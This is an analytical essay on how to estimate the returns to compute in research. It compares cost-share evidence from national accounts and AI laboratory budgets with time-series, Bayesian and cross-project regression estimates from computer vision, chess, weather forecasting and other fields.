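Suppose a laboratory with a = 0.15 and b = 0.30 spends $5 million on compute and $5 million on researchers. Moving $50,000 from compute to salaries cuts compute by 1%, which lowers output by 0.15%, and adds 1% more researchers, which raises it by 0.30%. This raises output overall, so the laboratory should keep moving money until it spends $3.33 million on compute and $6.67 million on researchers. At that point, moving another $33,300 cuts compute by 1% but adds only 0.5% more researchers, so the loss and the gain are both 0.15%. The two budgets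 are then in the ratio 1 to 2, the same as a to b.

The general rule is that the last dollar spent on each input should bring the same amount of new knowledge. Write Y for new knowledge per period and p for the price of each input. One more unit of compute adds a · Y/C, and a dollar buys 1/p_C units, so the condition is

a · Y / (p_C · C) = b · Y / (p_L · L)

Output appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is that spending on compute and spending on researchers stand in the ratio a to b. Compute's share of the budget, S, is therefore

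S = a/(a + b)

Dollars are the right unit here, although they are a misleading measure of how much compute a sector has. If the price of an operation halves, a laboratory with this production function buys twice as many operations and spends the same amount.

The method also avoids one form of reverse causation, which Douglas and Verstyuk mention as a flaw of regressions. If managers give a promising project more of both inputs, a regression overstates how productive each input is, but the ratio between them need not change.

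Cunningham and colleagues derive, without assuming any particular equation, that compute's share of spending gives its elasticity as a fraction of the total, at the mix of inputs the laboratory has chosen. If compute and researchers replace each other more or less easily than in the standard equation, the share will change as compute gets cheaper, and one year's figure won't apply to another.

### The missing returns to scale

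A share gives only the ratio of the two elasticities. To get a itself, one has to multiply by the returns to scale, a + b, which is the percentage rise in new knowledge when both inputs rise by 1%:

a = S · (a + b)

With constant returns, a + b = 1, and a share of 0.20 means a = 0.20. If a + b = 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, the same share means a = 0.10, although a laboratory's accounts would be identical in both cases.

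Besiroglu and colleagues ran the calculation in reverse for computer vision, using estimated elasticities to work out the budget an optimising laboratory would choose. The resulting compute shares were 29% to 44%. These are well above 0.20, while the pooled elasticities behind them (0.145 and 0.176) are below it, because a + b was less than 0.5 in that data. An economist who saw only the optimal budgets for the pooled data and assumed constant returns would have put a at 0.34 to 0.37, more than twice the regression estimate.

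Cunningham and colleagues treat constant returns as a harmless convention. They combine compute and staff into an index of research effort, which has constant returns by definition, and leave any diminishing returns to a second number, the response of discovery to effort. For the immediate elasticity this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to estimate the second number. For the long-run elasticity it helps more, because

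a/(1 − φ) = S · (a + b)/(1 − φ)

and, in a sector that grows steadily, the last factor equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at roughly 1 for AI. On their figures, then, the long-run compute elasticity is about the same as the compute share, and there is no need to know a + b and φ separately.

### The estimate of 0.20

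Douglas and Verstyuk took their share from the 2017 US national accounts. For the "scientific research and development services" industry, they divided employees' pay by value added (an industry's sales minus what it buys from other industries) and got about 80%. They assigned the other 20% to capital, treated all capital as compute, and assumed constant returns, which gives a = 0.20 and b = 0.80. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives a capital share of 0.45.

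They then tested the number on AI. They used an equation with these two exponents, and its inputs were the number of computer scientists and an estimate of the stock of American computing power, built from investment figures and hardware prices. They fitted only one constant for each measure of output, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope. The table gives R², the fraction of each series' variation that the equation accounts for.

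| Measure of AI output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Benchmark index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image recognition | 12 | 0.66 |

It is impressive that a number from one industry's payroll records fits at all, but a high R² is easy to get here because all these series rise over time, and so does the prediction. If a series grew at a constant rate, a model that got the rate wrong by a third would still have an R² of 0.89. With researcher numbers fixed, that tolerance would allow any a between about 0.13 and 0.27. The data are also sparse, with only one observation every ten years before 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", the slumps in AI funding of the 1970s and of the late 1980s and 1990s, do not stand out from the trend, but so few observations could hardly have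 shown them.

The equation could also explain why AI papers and patents double every ten years while compute doubles every two. In ten years compute doubles five times, growing by a factor of 32, and 32 raised to the power 0.20 is 2. With the economy-wide share of 0.45, output would have doubled about every four and a half years.

This account holds only if the number of researchers, whose exponent is four times as large, did not grow. Douglas and Verstyuk's data show that employment in computer science grew faster than total employment, although the growth slowed after 2000. If the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, the same equation implies that output would double every seven and a half years instead of ten. Something would have to offset the extra researchers. Ideas could have become harder to find, and a φ of about −0.3 would be enough, but the equation has no term for existing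 knowledge. The errors also suggest a missing offset, because papers and patents mostly lie above the prediction in the early years and below it in the last decade, which means they grew more slowly than the equation predicts.

Benchmark results err in the opposite direction, since they grew much faster than papers. If research compute doubled every six months, as compute for milestone models did, output would double every two and a half years at a = 0.20, in line with the benchmarks. So the same exponent can match papers with one compute series and benchmarks with another, and we can't tell from the fit which pairing is right.

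Using one year's share for the whole period creates a smaller problem. The capital share of the American economy has risen over recent decades. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that if research services followed the same trend, 0.20 is too high for the earlier years. They used only recent data because official industry definitions have changed too often for a consistent series.

### Universities and AI laboratories

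American universities spend a far smaller share of their money on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues use National Science Foundation survey data in which capital equipment and software made up roughly 4% of direct research spending. The share for science and engineering overall was about 6% in 2020. It was 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics and materials science, and most fields were between 3% and 20%. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study of Belgian companies in which capital made up less than 15% of research spending.

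These percentages are shares of all research spending, including materials and travel, so they are not quite comparable with the 20% for research services. If a department spends $60 on pay, $6 on equipment and $34 on everything else, equipment is 6% of its total spending but 9% of its spending on equipment and pay. The equipment also includes microscopes and lasers, so computers account for only part of it.

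AI laboratories are at the other extreme. The table compares Epoch AI's figures for three of them with figures for the two older kinds of research. For the laboratories, the share is spending on research compute divided by the total of research compute and staff costs.

| Research | Share | a if a + b = 1 | a if a + b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities, science and engineering (all equipment, 2020) | 6% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
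| US research services (everything except pay, 2017) | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Anthropic (2025) | 59% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Z.ai (first half of 2025) | 72% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | 75% | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The staff costs cover all the companies' employees, including salespeople, and Anthropic's figure also contains some other expenses. Both make compute's share of research spending look smaller than it is. But research compute includes the final training of released models, which adds little to knowledge. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of research compute at both MiniMax and Z.ai. Even if half of research compute were removed, the shares would be 60% and 56%.

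An older estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues similarly put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing leading models. EconoTimes's figures from Anthropic's latest accounts imply that compute for research and customers together made up 53% of operating costs in the first half of 2026.

### Whether 0.20 is an upper bound

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that 0.20 could be an upper bound on a, because they credit compute with everything that labour does not explain, although other inputs, such as energy, also contribute. Energy is a poor example because a research company buys its electricity from another industry. Value added excludes the cost of that electricity, so it can't be part of the 20%.

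The industry's capital income includes what its buildings and laboratory instruments earn. If they earned half of it, the compute share would be 0.10. The remainder after wages also includes profit. Suppose a company with value added of $100 million pays its staff $70 million, spends $18 million on its computers and keeps $12 million as profit. The remainder is 30% of value added, but compute is only about 20% of the company's costs. Both are reasons to treat the remainder as an upper bound on the compute share.

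Rented compute has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. Consider a company with sales of $100 million that pays its staff $48 million, rents $40 million of cloud computing, and has $12 million left over for its own equipment. The rent goes to another industry, so the company's value added is $60 million. Pay is 80% of that and the remainder is 20%, the same split as in American research services, yet the company spends nearly as much on compute as on people. If it had spent the $40 million on its own machines instead, the remainder would have been 52% of value added for the same research.

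Renting on this scale is normal in AI. The newsletter capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The national accounts method would not work at all for some laboratories. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025 and compute costs of $192 million. If it rented those computers, its sales minus its purchases were negative, and pay divided by a negative number is not a meaningful share. The 2017 figure may not cover such companies anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a share sale, lists the company under the industry code for packaged software.

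So the upper bound is believable for conventional research companies that own their computers, provided that returns to scale are constant or diminishing. It does not apply to AI laboratories. With a compute share of 56%, the lowest of the adjusted figures above, a would fall below 0.20 only if a + b were less than 0.36, and even the vision data gave a higher sum. But this assumes that the laboratories' budgets reflect the true elasticities, which they might not for several reasons.

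**Subsidised compute.** Many academics use a national or university supercomputer without paying for it. Judging by their spending, compute would seem to contribute nothing. A discount distorts the estimate less, because a researcher who pays half price can still adjust spending until the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of output. The share should then use what the researcher pays. If that is $20 for compute and $80 for staff, the compute share is 20%. Adding back the subsidy would raise the compute bill to $40 and the share to 33%, which is too high.

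**Market power in chips.** Douglas and Verstyuk considered whether high chip prices, in a market with few producers, would inflate the capital share. They answered that they had calculated the share from pay, not from payments for chips. A stronger answer is that high prices alone don't distort a cost share, since a laboratory facing them buys fewer chips. The share does understate what compute contributes when a laboratory is so large that its own orders push prices up. If ordering 10% more compute raises the price of all of it by 2%, each extra unit effectively costs 20% more than the listed price, so the laboratory buys less. With equal elasticities for compute and researchers, it would spend 45% on compute instead of 50%. Rationing by the chip maker also makes the share understate compute's contribution.

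**Spending on future returns.** According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts a "$441 billion asterisk" beside Anthropic's results because of its commitments. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' funding comes more from investors who expect future returns than from current revenue. The method uses only how a laboratory divides its budget, so the budget's size doesn't matter by itself. But companies must reserve data centres long before they need them, while they can hire people fairly quickly. If a laboratory would normally split its budget evenly between compute and staff, but also pays this year for an equal amount of compute for next year, its compute share appears as 67%. Rapid expansion therefore probably makes AI companies' current compute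 shares too high.

### What firms believe

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares carry information about the elasticities even if laboratories do not minimise costs, because a company's spending reflects what it believes each input would add. If so, the three AI companies act as if 1% more compute would add between 1.4 and 3 times as much as 1% more staff. In the vision regressions, 1% more compute adds little more than half as much as 1% more staff.

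The companies' judgement deserves some weight. They have run thousands of experiments that outsiders haven't seen, and are risking their own and their investors' money. The vision data also end in 2021 and cover only two image recognition tasks, whereas these companies mostly work on language models. But the companies hire from the same pool of people and watch what their rivals buy, so their views are hardly independent, and they could all agree and still overrate compute.

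Their results might not reveal it either, because a wrong division of the budget reduces output surprisingly little. The laboratory with a = 0.15 and b = 0.30 should spend a third of its money on compute. It would lose only 2.5% of its new knowledge per period if it spent half, and about 13% if it spent 72%, which is Z.ai's share. A company whose algorithms improve threefold every year could easily miss a shortfall of that size, unless it gave some of its teams a different mix and compared the results.

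## Estimating from one sector's history

A company's budget reflects what its managers expect from compute. The history of a whole field also includes what happened as its compute grew, often by a factor of a million within a few decades. Erdil and colleagues survey four ways of turning such a history into an estimate: dividing growth rates, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference. All four start from a knowledge production function with a single research input I, which stands for researchers, compute and everything else together:

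growth rate of knowledge = θ · I^λ / A^(1−φ)

Here λ is the percentage rise in new knowledge per period from 1% more of every input, which equals a + b in the version with two inputs. The four methods estimate r = λ/(1−φ), the long-run response to all inputs, better than any other quantity. Estimating the response to compute alone takes a further step, which is usually harder than estimating r.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

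If knowledge and research input both grow at steady rates, the top and bottom of the fraction above must grow equally fast. That gives λ · g_I = (1−φ) · g_A, where g is a yearly growth rate, and therefore

r = g_A / g_I

From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r, the ratio of these growth rates, is about 0.27. The method needs just these two averages. Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough calculations.

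Bloom and colleagues use a closely related method. They assume λ = 1 and report 1−φ, which is then the reciprocal of r. Converted to r, their results are about 0.29 for the US economy, 5 for computer chips and 0.14 for corn. For cotton, r is 0.40 with one measure of crop research and −1.1 with another, though a negative return makes no sense here.

None of these figures is a return to compute. In a field with a = 0.15, b = 0.30 and φ = 0.5, where compute grows by 60% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, knowledge grows by (0.15 · 60 + 0.30 · 20)/0.5 = 30% a year. The ratio's value depends on the growth rate in the denominator.

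| Denominator | Ratio | True long-run elasticity for that input |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Researchers, 20% | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Both, weighted by a and b, 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the last ratio is right, because the 30% growth in knowledge came from both inputs.

Bloom and colleagues measure research input as total research spending, including laboratory equipment, divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. A dollar spent on chips therefore counts the same as a dollar spent on scientists, and the ratio describes research as a whole. This measure also misses the fall in computer prices. Suppose a laboratory splits its budget evenly between chips and staff, both budgets grow 10% a year faster than wages, and compute gets 30% a year cheaper relative to wages. Staff then grows by 10% a year and compute by 40%, so the combined input grows by 25%. Spending divided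 by wages grows by only 10%, which makes r two and a half times too high. This error would matter a great deal for an AI laboratory, though it would hardly have mattered for corn breeding in 1970.

### Fitting the whole series

With figures for every year, an economist can use the irregularities in the data as well as the average growth. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a linear regression:

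log(growth rate of knowledge) = log θ + λ · log I − (1−φ) · log A + error

Replacing λ · log I with a · log C + b · log L would give the compute elasticity directly. The method needs short intervals, because research input should change little within each one. It also needs knowledge to rise in every interval, because only a positive growth rate has a logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so it doesn't meet this condition. Longer intervals would smooth out the fall but let the inputs change more within each one.

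Maximum likelihood can handle such a series. The economist writes down a model in which progress is partly random, then finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. The model can allow for years of decline and sudden jumps. Erdil and colleagues consider this the most accurate of the four methods when data are plentiful and the model of the randomness is right. If that model is wrong, regression may be safer. They found that seemingly small changes in how the randomness is modeled could shift the estimates substantially.

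For US productivity, the method gave λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and 1−φ = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Both estimates are too vague to use, although 66 yearly observations went into them. Productivity and research input rose together so closely that their correlation was 0.974. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues suggest that a correlation of ρ between two explanatory variables reduces the useful sample to

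effective observations = n · (1 − ρ²)

which turns 67 years into about three. The ratio r survives this better, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if one rules out negative values of λ in advance. A statistical test could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13). In other words, the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research had any effect on productivity at all.

The free chess program Stockfish gave a clearer answer, because its research input and its progress moved together much less closely. The output was its algorithmic efficiency, with 255 observations between 2013 and 2024. The input was the number of tests per day on the platform where the project tries out proposed changes. The estimates, with approximate 95% intervals from their standard errors, were:

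- **λ:** 0.39 (0.24 to 0.55)
- **1−φ:** 0.48 (0.35 to 0.61)
- **r:** 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12)

This time the test rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The fitted model assigned the later observations about 16 times the probability that a model without research input did, which is a moderate advantage.

Tests use computer time, so 0.39 is the survey's closest estimate of an elasticity for experimental compute. But it includes some of the programmers' contribution, because somebody has to think of a change for every test. Contributors may also run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues could not find an instrument to correct for this.

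Dividing growth rates would have given a much higher r for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, which is almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.83. The ratio method assumes that tests growing at 23% a year could sustain 55% annual efficiency growth indefinitely. On the fitted values, they could sustain only 0.83 · 23 = 19% a year, and the rest is early progress that should fade.

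### One observation and a prior

For many fields, the only figure available is an average rate of progress over a decade or two. That is too little data for a regression, but Bayesian inference can use it to narrow a prior, the range of values that seem plausible before one looks at the data. Erdil and colleagues used a very wide prior, with a 90% interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on a single rate of progress for each of four kinds of software. They used the number of people publishing on the subject as the input.

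| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

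A single observation narrows the range surprisingly far, but part of the narrowing comes from the prior, which treats steady growth, with knowledge growing at r times the rate of the input, as the typical case. The ratio method rests on the same assumption, so it is unsurprising that the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning almost match the ratios. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of prior has a significant effect. The separate parameters remain much less certain. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

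The progress figures are rough too. The SAT solver figure combines the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a remark in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

An r above 1 matters because software progress could then speed itself up if AI systems did the research. In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, with very wide uncertainty. The true values are probably lower than these estimates. Counting authors leaves out compute, which in AI grew much faster than the number of researchers. In the example above, this omission turns an r of 0.90 into 1.50. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns of an upward bias, because the existing estimates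 all come from a period of rapid growth in compute.

### Five records of computing power

Thompson and colleagues measured compute directly. For five fields, they regressed performance on the logarithm of compute, with no separate term for researchers. The table shows the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in compute, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Field | Observations | Gain | 95% interval | R² |
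|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 209 to 275 | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 198 to 294 | 0.49 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 to 11.4 | 0.87 |
| BP's exploratory drilling | 33 | 43 percentage points more successes | 37 to 49 | 0.85 |

Most of these intervals are narrow, but they are valid only if the observations are independent and nothing else was improving performance at the same time as compute.

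Converting gains measured in absolute units into elasticities requires a baseline, and the result depends on which one is used. In weather forecasting, 1% more compute was associated with an error about 0.0014°F smaller. Relative to the 1972 error of 5.8°F, that is an improvement of 0.025%, or an elasticity of about 0.025. Relative to the 2017 error of 3.0°F, the elasticity is 0.048, nearly double, even though the gain in degrees is the same. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, which forces the elasticity to be constant, and got 0.036.

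The fit does not show which form is right. The straight line has the higher R² in chess, weather and oil, and the power law has it in Go and, very slightly, in protein folding. Their predictions diverge only far outside the data. After nine more tenfold increases in compute, the weather forecast error would be zero under the straight line and 1.4°F under the power law.

Thompson and colleagues mainly conclude that linear gains in performance require exponential growth in compute, whereas economists usually assume a power law. In chess, this difference comes entirely from the rating system. Elo ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds follow a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.6.

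A similar dispute surrounds the work on computer chips. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but rose 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They conclude that the result depends on the choice of unit. Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" does depend on it, but both figures fit the same knowledge production function, with φ at about 0.8, in which each researcher adds far more transistors than before but a smaller percentage.

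The long-run elasticity r depends on the unit used to measure progress. If chip progress is measured by how many transistors fit along a line instead of in an area, it grows half as fast, so r falls from 5 to 2.5 without any change in the engineering. The immediate compute elasticity a does not have this problem, because it compares two amounts of new knowledge at the same starting level, and a change of scale multiplies both by the same factor. Regressing each year's improvement on compute, with the level of performance held constant, would therefore avoid much of this problem. Thompson and colleagues regressed the level itself, so their coefficients mix a with the long-run response, the contribution of researchers and the direct benefit of running a program on a faster machine.

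### The engineering case for causation

Two series that both rise for fifty years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues accept this and rest their case mainly on tests that engineers carried out. Before the US weather agency buys a larger computer, it can let a forecast that normally has to be ready in one hour run for two. If the forecast improves, the agency includes the result in its funding application. Thompson added in an interview, *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation* (Zewe, 2022), that forecasts improved abruptly whenever the agency installed a larger computer.

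A second argument is that the owners of these computers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and would have spent less if the extra power had been useless. This spending, much like the budgets of AI companies, is evidence that the owners believed the extra power was useful. In chess, spending did fall after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The tests are good evidence that compute improves performance. In chess, they also suggest an effect similar in size to the historical figure of 242 Elo points. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, and the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use for Stockfish implies about 330.

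In protein folding, the test showed a much smaller gain than the historical data. The Rosetta@home project, which runs on tens of thousands of computers around the world, gave its existing software more computation for each protein. Thompson and colleagues describe the gain on the hardest proteins as 3% for every tenfold increase, but the coefficient in their regression is 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. The gain in the historical data is 6.7 points, so even a gain of 3 points would be less than half as large.

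The most likely reason is that the later protein systems, such as AlphaFold, had better methods as well as bigger computers. Thompson told Zewe that users have to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of more compute. Some of those redesigns would have been useless on older machines, so compute is partly responsible for their effect, but a historical regression attributes all of it to compute. The agency's two-hour forecast has the opposite limitation, because it measures the effect of compute on a finished model and leaves out any discoveries the bigger machine might allow. So the tests settle the direction of causation for performance, but they don't show how much new knowledge compute produces.

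### When everything grows together

Suppose a field's new knowledge per period grows by 7% a year, its compute by 35% and its researchers by 3%. Take φ = 0, so that past discoveries neither help nor hinder. One explanation is a = 0.2 and b = 0, since 0.2 · 35 = 7. Another is a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, with 2% a year from an unmeasured source such as better instruments, since 3.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 7. Both fit every observation exactly. The assumption about φ matters just as much. At φ = 0.5, the data would also fit a = 0.1 and b = 0 with no unmeasured source.

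The two explanations give different forecasts once compute departs from its trend. If compute stopped growing for three years, new knowledge per period would stay flat under the first explanation and rise by 11% under the second. If compute growth fell by half, output growth would fall from 7% to 3.5% under the first and to 5.25% under the second.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this kind of forecast for the length of tasks AI can complete. In its main model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so halving compute growth halves the growth of task length. Adding researchers as an input reduces the loss of growth only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. But in both versions, all long-run progress comes from growing inputs. An unmeasured source of progress, like the 2% in the example, would reduce the slowdown further.

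A high R² does not rule out the problem, because both explanations in the example have an R² of 1. A better check is how closely the logarithm of compute follows a straight line over time. In weather forecasting, the calendar year accounts for 98% of its variation, so a regression on the year would probably predict forecast errors about as well as a regression on computing power. Adding the year as a second explanatory variable should then make the interval for compute much wider. Thompson and colleagues removed a time trend only for BP, and they appear to have calculated the standard error as if that trend were known exactly, which would make BP's interval too narrow.

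Another check uses first differences, regressing the change in performance between consecutive observations on the change in compute. The constant term then absorbs steady growth from any other source, and the estimated effect of compute reflects only the changes in performance that accompanied changes in compute. Thompson and colleagues ran this check for all five fields. The table compares the results with their original estimates. It also shows the result of applying the rule for effective observations to the correlation between compute and time.

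| Field | Variation in compute explained by the year | Effective observations | First-difference estimate as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 3.7 | 38% |
| Go | 74% | 27 | 85% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 98% | 0.4 | 64% |
| Protein folding | 16% | 4.2 | 112% |
| BP's exploratory drilling | 94% | 2.0 | 51% |

The Go estimate held up best, falling only from 246 points to 209, and Go has by far the most independent variation in compute. The chess estimate fell to 93 points, not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The chess check has 82 observations and the original regression only 31, so they cannot come from the same sample. The protein folding estimate also held up, but it rests on just four differences. For weather, the three-day result held up, but the estimates for four to seven days ahead were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which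 casts some doubt on the claim that forecasts jump when a new computer arrives.

First differences can understate the effect, because they measure only the immediate response and programmers may need years to adapt their methods to a new machine. Errors in the data also make up a larger part of a one-year change than of a fifty-year trend, which pushes the estimate towards zero. The true effect on performance may therefore lie between the two sets of estimates.

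Predicting held-back data, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish, helps distinguish between explanations only if the trend in inputs changes at some point. In the example above, both explanations would predict the last fifth of the data perfectly.

This problem takes another form in AI research, because compute can also affect the measure of output. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gain in the efficiency of language models between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a greater proportion of compute in larger training runs. Measured efficiency would therefore have kept rising as companies built bigger models, even in years without a new discovery, and in a regression,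 that rise would look like knowledge that compute had produced.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate algorithmic progress from growth in training compute by fitting models' capability to their training compute, with a term for algorithm quality that can rise over time. This gives a better measure of algorithmic progress over time, provided better algorithms help small and large models equally. It is still unknown whether researchers or experimental compute produced that progress, and both grew rapidly throughout the period.

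## Estimating from differences between projects, firms and sectors

Comparing teams within the same year avoids confusing the effect of compute with the effect of time. If two teams started from the same published knowledge in 2019 and one had ten times as much compute, the date can't explain the difference in their results, but the teams' talent and the quality of their ideas still can.

### The sector-panel regression

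With data on several sectors over several years, the knowledge production function becomes

log gᵢₜ = a · log Cᵢₜ + b · log Lᵢₜ − (1−φ) · log Aᵢₜ + sᵢ + yₜ + error

Here g is the growth rate of knowledge, i is the sector and t is the year. The sector effect s is a separate constant for each sector, and the year effect y is a separate constant for each year.

Suppose that over five years log compute rises by 1.0 in weather forecasting and by 0.4 in drug research. After an adjustment for researchers and existing knowledge, log output rises by 0.25 in weather forecasting and by 0.16 in drug research. The regression compares the two sectors: log compute rises by 0.6 more in weather forecasting and log output by 0.09 more, so a = 0.09/0.6 = 0.15. The year effects absorb the remaining growth of 0.10, which both sectors share. Dividing output growth by compute growth within each sector would attribute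 this shared growth to compute and give elasticities of 0.25 and 0.40.

Sector effects remove whatever makes one sector permanently more productive than another, such as better data or easier problems. They also remove much of the effect of the choice of units. For example, counting transistors along a line instead of in an area lowers log g by the same amount every year, which the sector effect absorbs. But it also doubles the coefficient on log A, so that coefficient should be free to differ between sectors.

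Year effects remove whatever affects all sectors alike, including recessions, the spread of the internet and the worldwide fall in compute prices. If cheaper chips raise every sector's compute by 40%, that growth contributes nothing to the estimate of a. This discards useful variation, since falling prices explain most of the growth in compute and no research team caused them. The estimate then depends on which sectors got more compute than usual, and some of them got it because their research was going well.

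Estimating φ is harder than estimating a. A lucky year raises a sector's knowledge stock, which stays high after output returns to normal. In a short panel with sector effects, this looks like ideas getting harder to find, so the estimate of φ comes out too low. Comparing projects within one field avoids the problem if every team can use the same published knowledge, because the year effects then control for the knowledge stock.

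### Vision models from 2012 to 2021

Besiroglu and colleagues made this kind of comparison between projects, and theirs is still the main direct estimate of a. They collected 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Some models sort photographs into 1,000 classes (the ImageNet test), and others find and label objects within a picture (the COCO test). They calculated each model's training compute either from the number of operations in the network or from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. They averaged the two results when they could use both methods.

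Test scores can't rise above 100%, but the knowledge stock in the equation has no ceiling. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore assumed that a score P and the underlying technology A are related by P = A/(1 + A), which makes A the odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P). The growth of technology from a baseline score P₀ to a new score P is then

g = log(P/P₀) + log((1 − P₀)/(1 − P))

A model that scores 80% against a baseline of 75% raises the odds from 3 to 4, so g = log(4/3) = 0.29. An improvement from 98% to 99% gives 0.70. The result is the same whether a test reports accuracy or errors, which was not true of Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index. Besiroglu and colleagues set the baseline at the median score of the models that papers of the time used for comparison.

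To measure researchers' human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The inputs were the authors' earlier papers and citations, their institution's rank and grants, and the size of the team. The network compressed these inputs into one number before making its predictions, and they used that number as their measure. On 4,081 papers not used in training, it accounted for more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as the usual measures based on citation counts.

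They then regressed log g on log compute and log human capital, with year effects and controls for extra training data and re-implementations of earlier work. A second version added a time trend. The intervals below are approximate and come from their standard errors.

| Task | Models | Version | a | 95% interval for a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | No trend | 0.111 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.246 |
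| Image classification | 96 | Trend | 0.140 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.350 |
| Object detection | 40 | No trend | 0.246 | 0.04 to 0.45 | 0.352 |
| Object detection | 40 | Trend | 0.253 | 0.08 to 0.43 | 0.319 |
| Pooled | 136 | No trend | 0.145 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.278 |
| Pooled | 136 | Trend | 0.176 | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.298 |

The elasticity for object detection is about twice that for image classification, but with only 40 models the gap could easily be due to chance. The estimates hardly changed when Besiroglu and colleagues re-ran the object detection regressions with every possible set of three models left out. Grouping the models into periods of six or eighteen months instead of a year gave pooled values between 0.13 and 0.15. The robustness checks list 0.132 and 0.142 for the yearly grouping, which differ from the pooled values above, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

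### What the vision estimate leaves in and out

These checks address whether the estimate is stable, but its meaning is also in question because Besiroglu and colleagues did not hold the hardware fixed when they measured output. If a team trained the baseline design, which scores 75%, for longer and reached 80%, the formula would record technological growth of 0.29 even though the team had discovered nothing. Part of the estimated elasticity is therefore probably the direct benefit of longer training runs. Training every paper's method with the same amount of compute would separate this benefit from the effect of new discoveries, but it would be expensive.

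The choice of baseline also has a large effect on the estimated elasticity. Suppose one model scores 80% and another, using ten times the compute, scores 82%. The elasticity is 0.09 with a baseline of 70%, 0.16 with 75% and 0.32 with 78%. A stronger baseline makes both improvements smaller, so the gap between them is proportionally larger. Using the median baseline prevents authors from inflating their improvements by choosing a weak one, but the elasticity still depends on the baseline.

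Failed projects are missing too. The regression can't include a model that does no better than its baseline, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and papers would seldom report such a model anyway. These omissions can hide the benefit of compute. Suppose small projects yield improvements of 5% or 15% with equal probability, and ten times the compute raises these to 7% and 21%, in line with a = 0.15. If journals accept only improvements above 6%, the published small projects all show 15%, while the large ones show either 7% or 21%. The regression would then give an elasticity of about −0.09.

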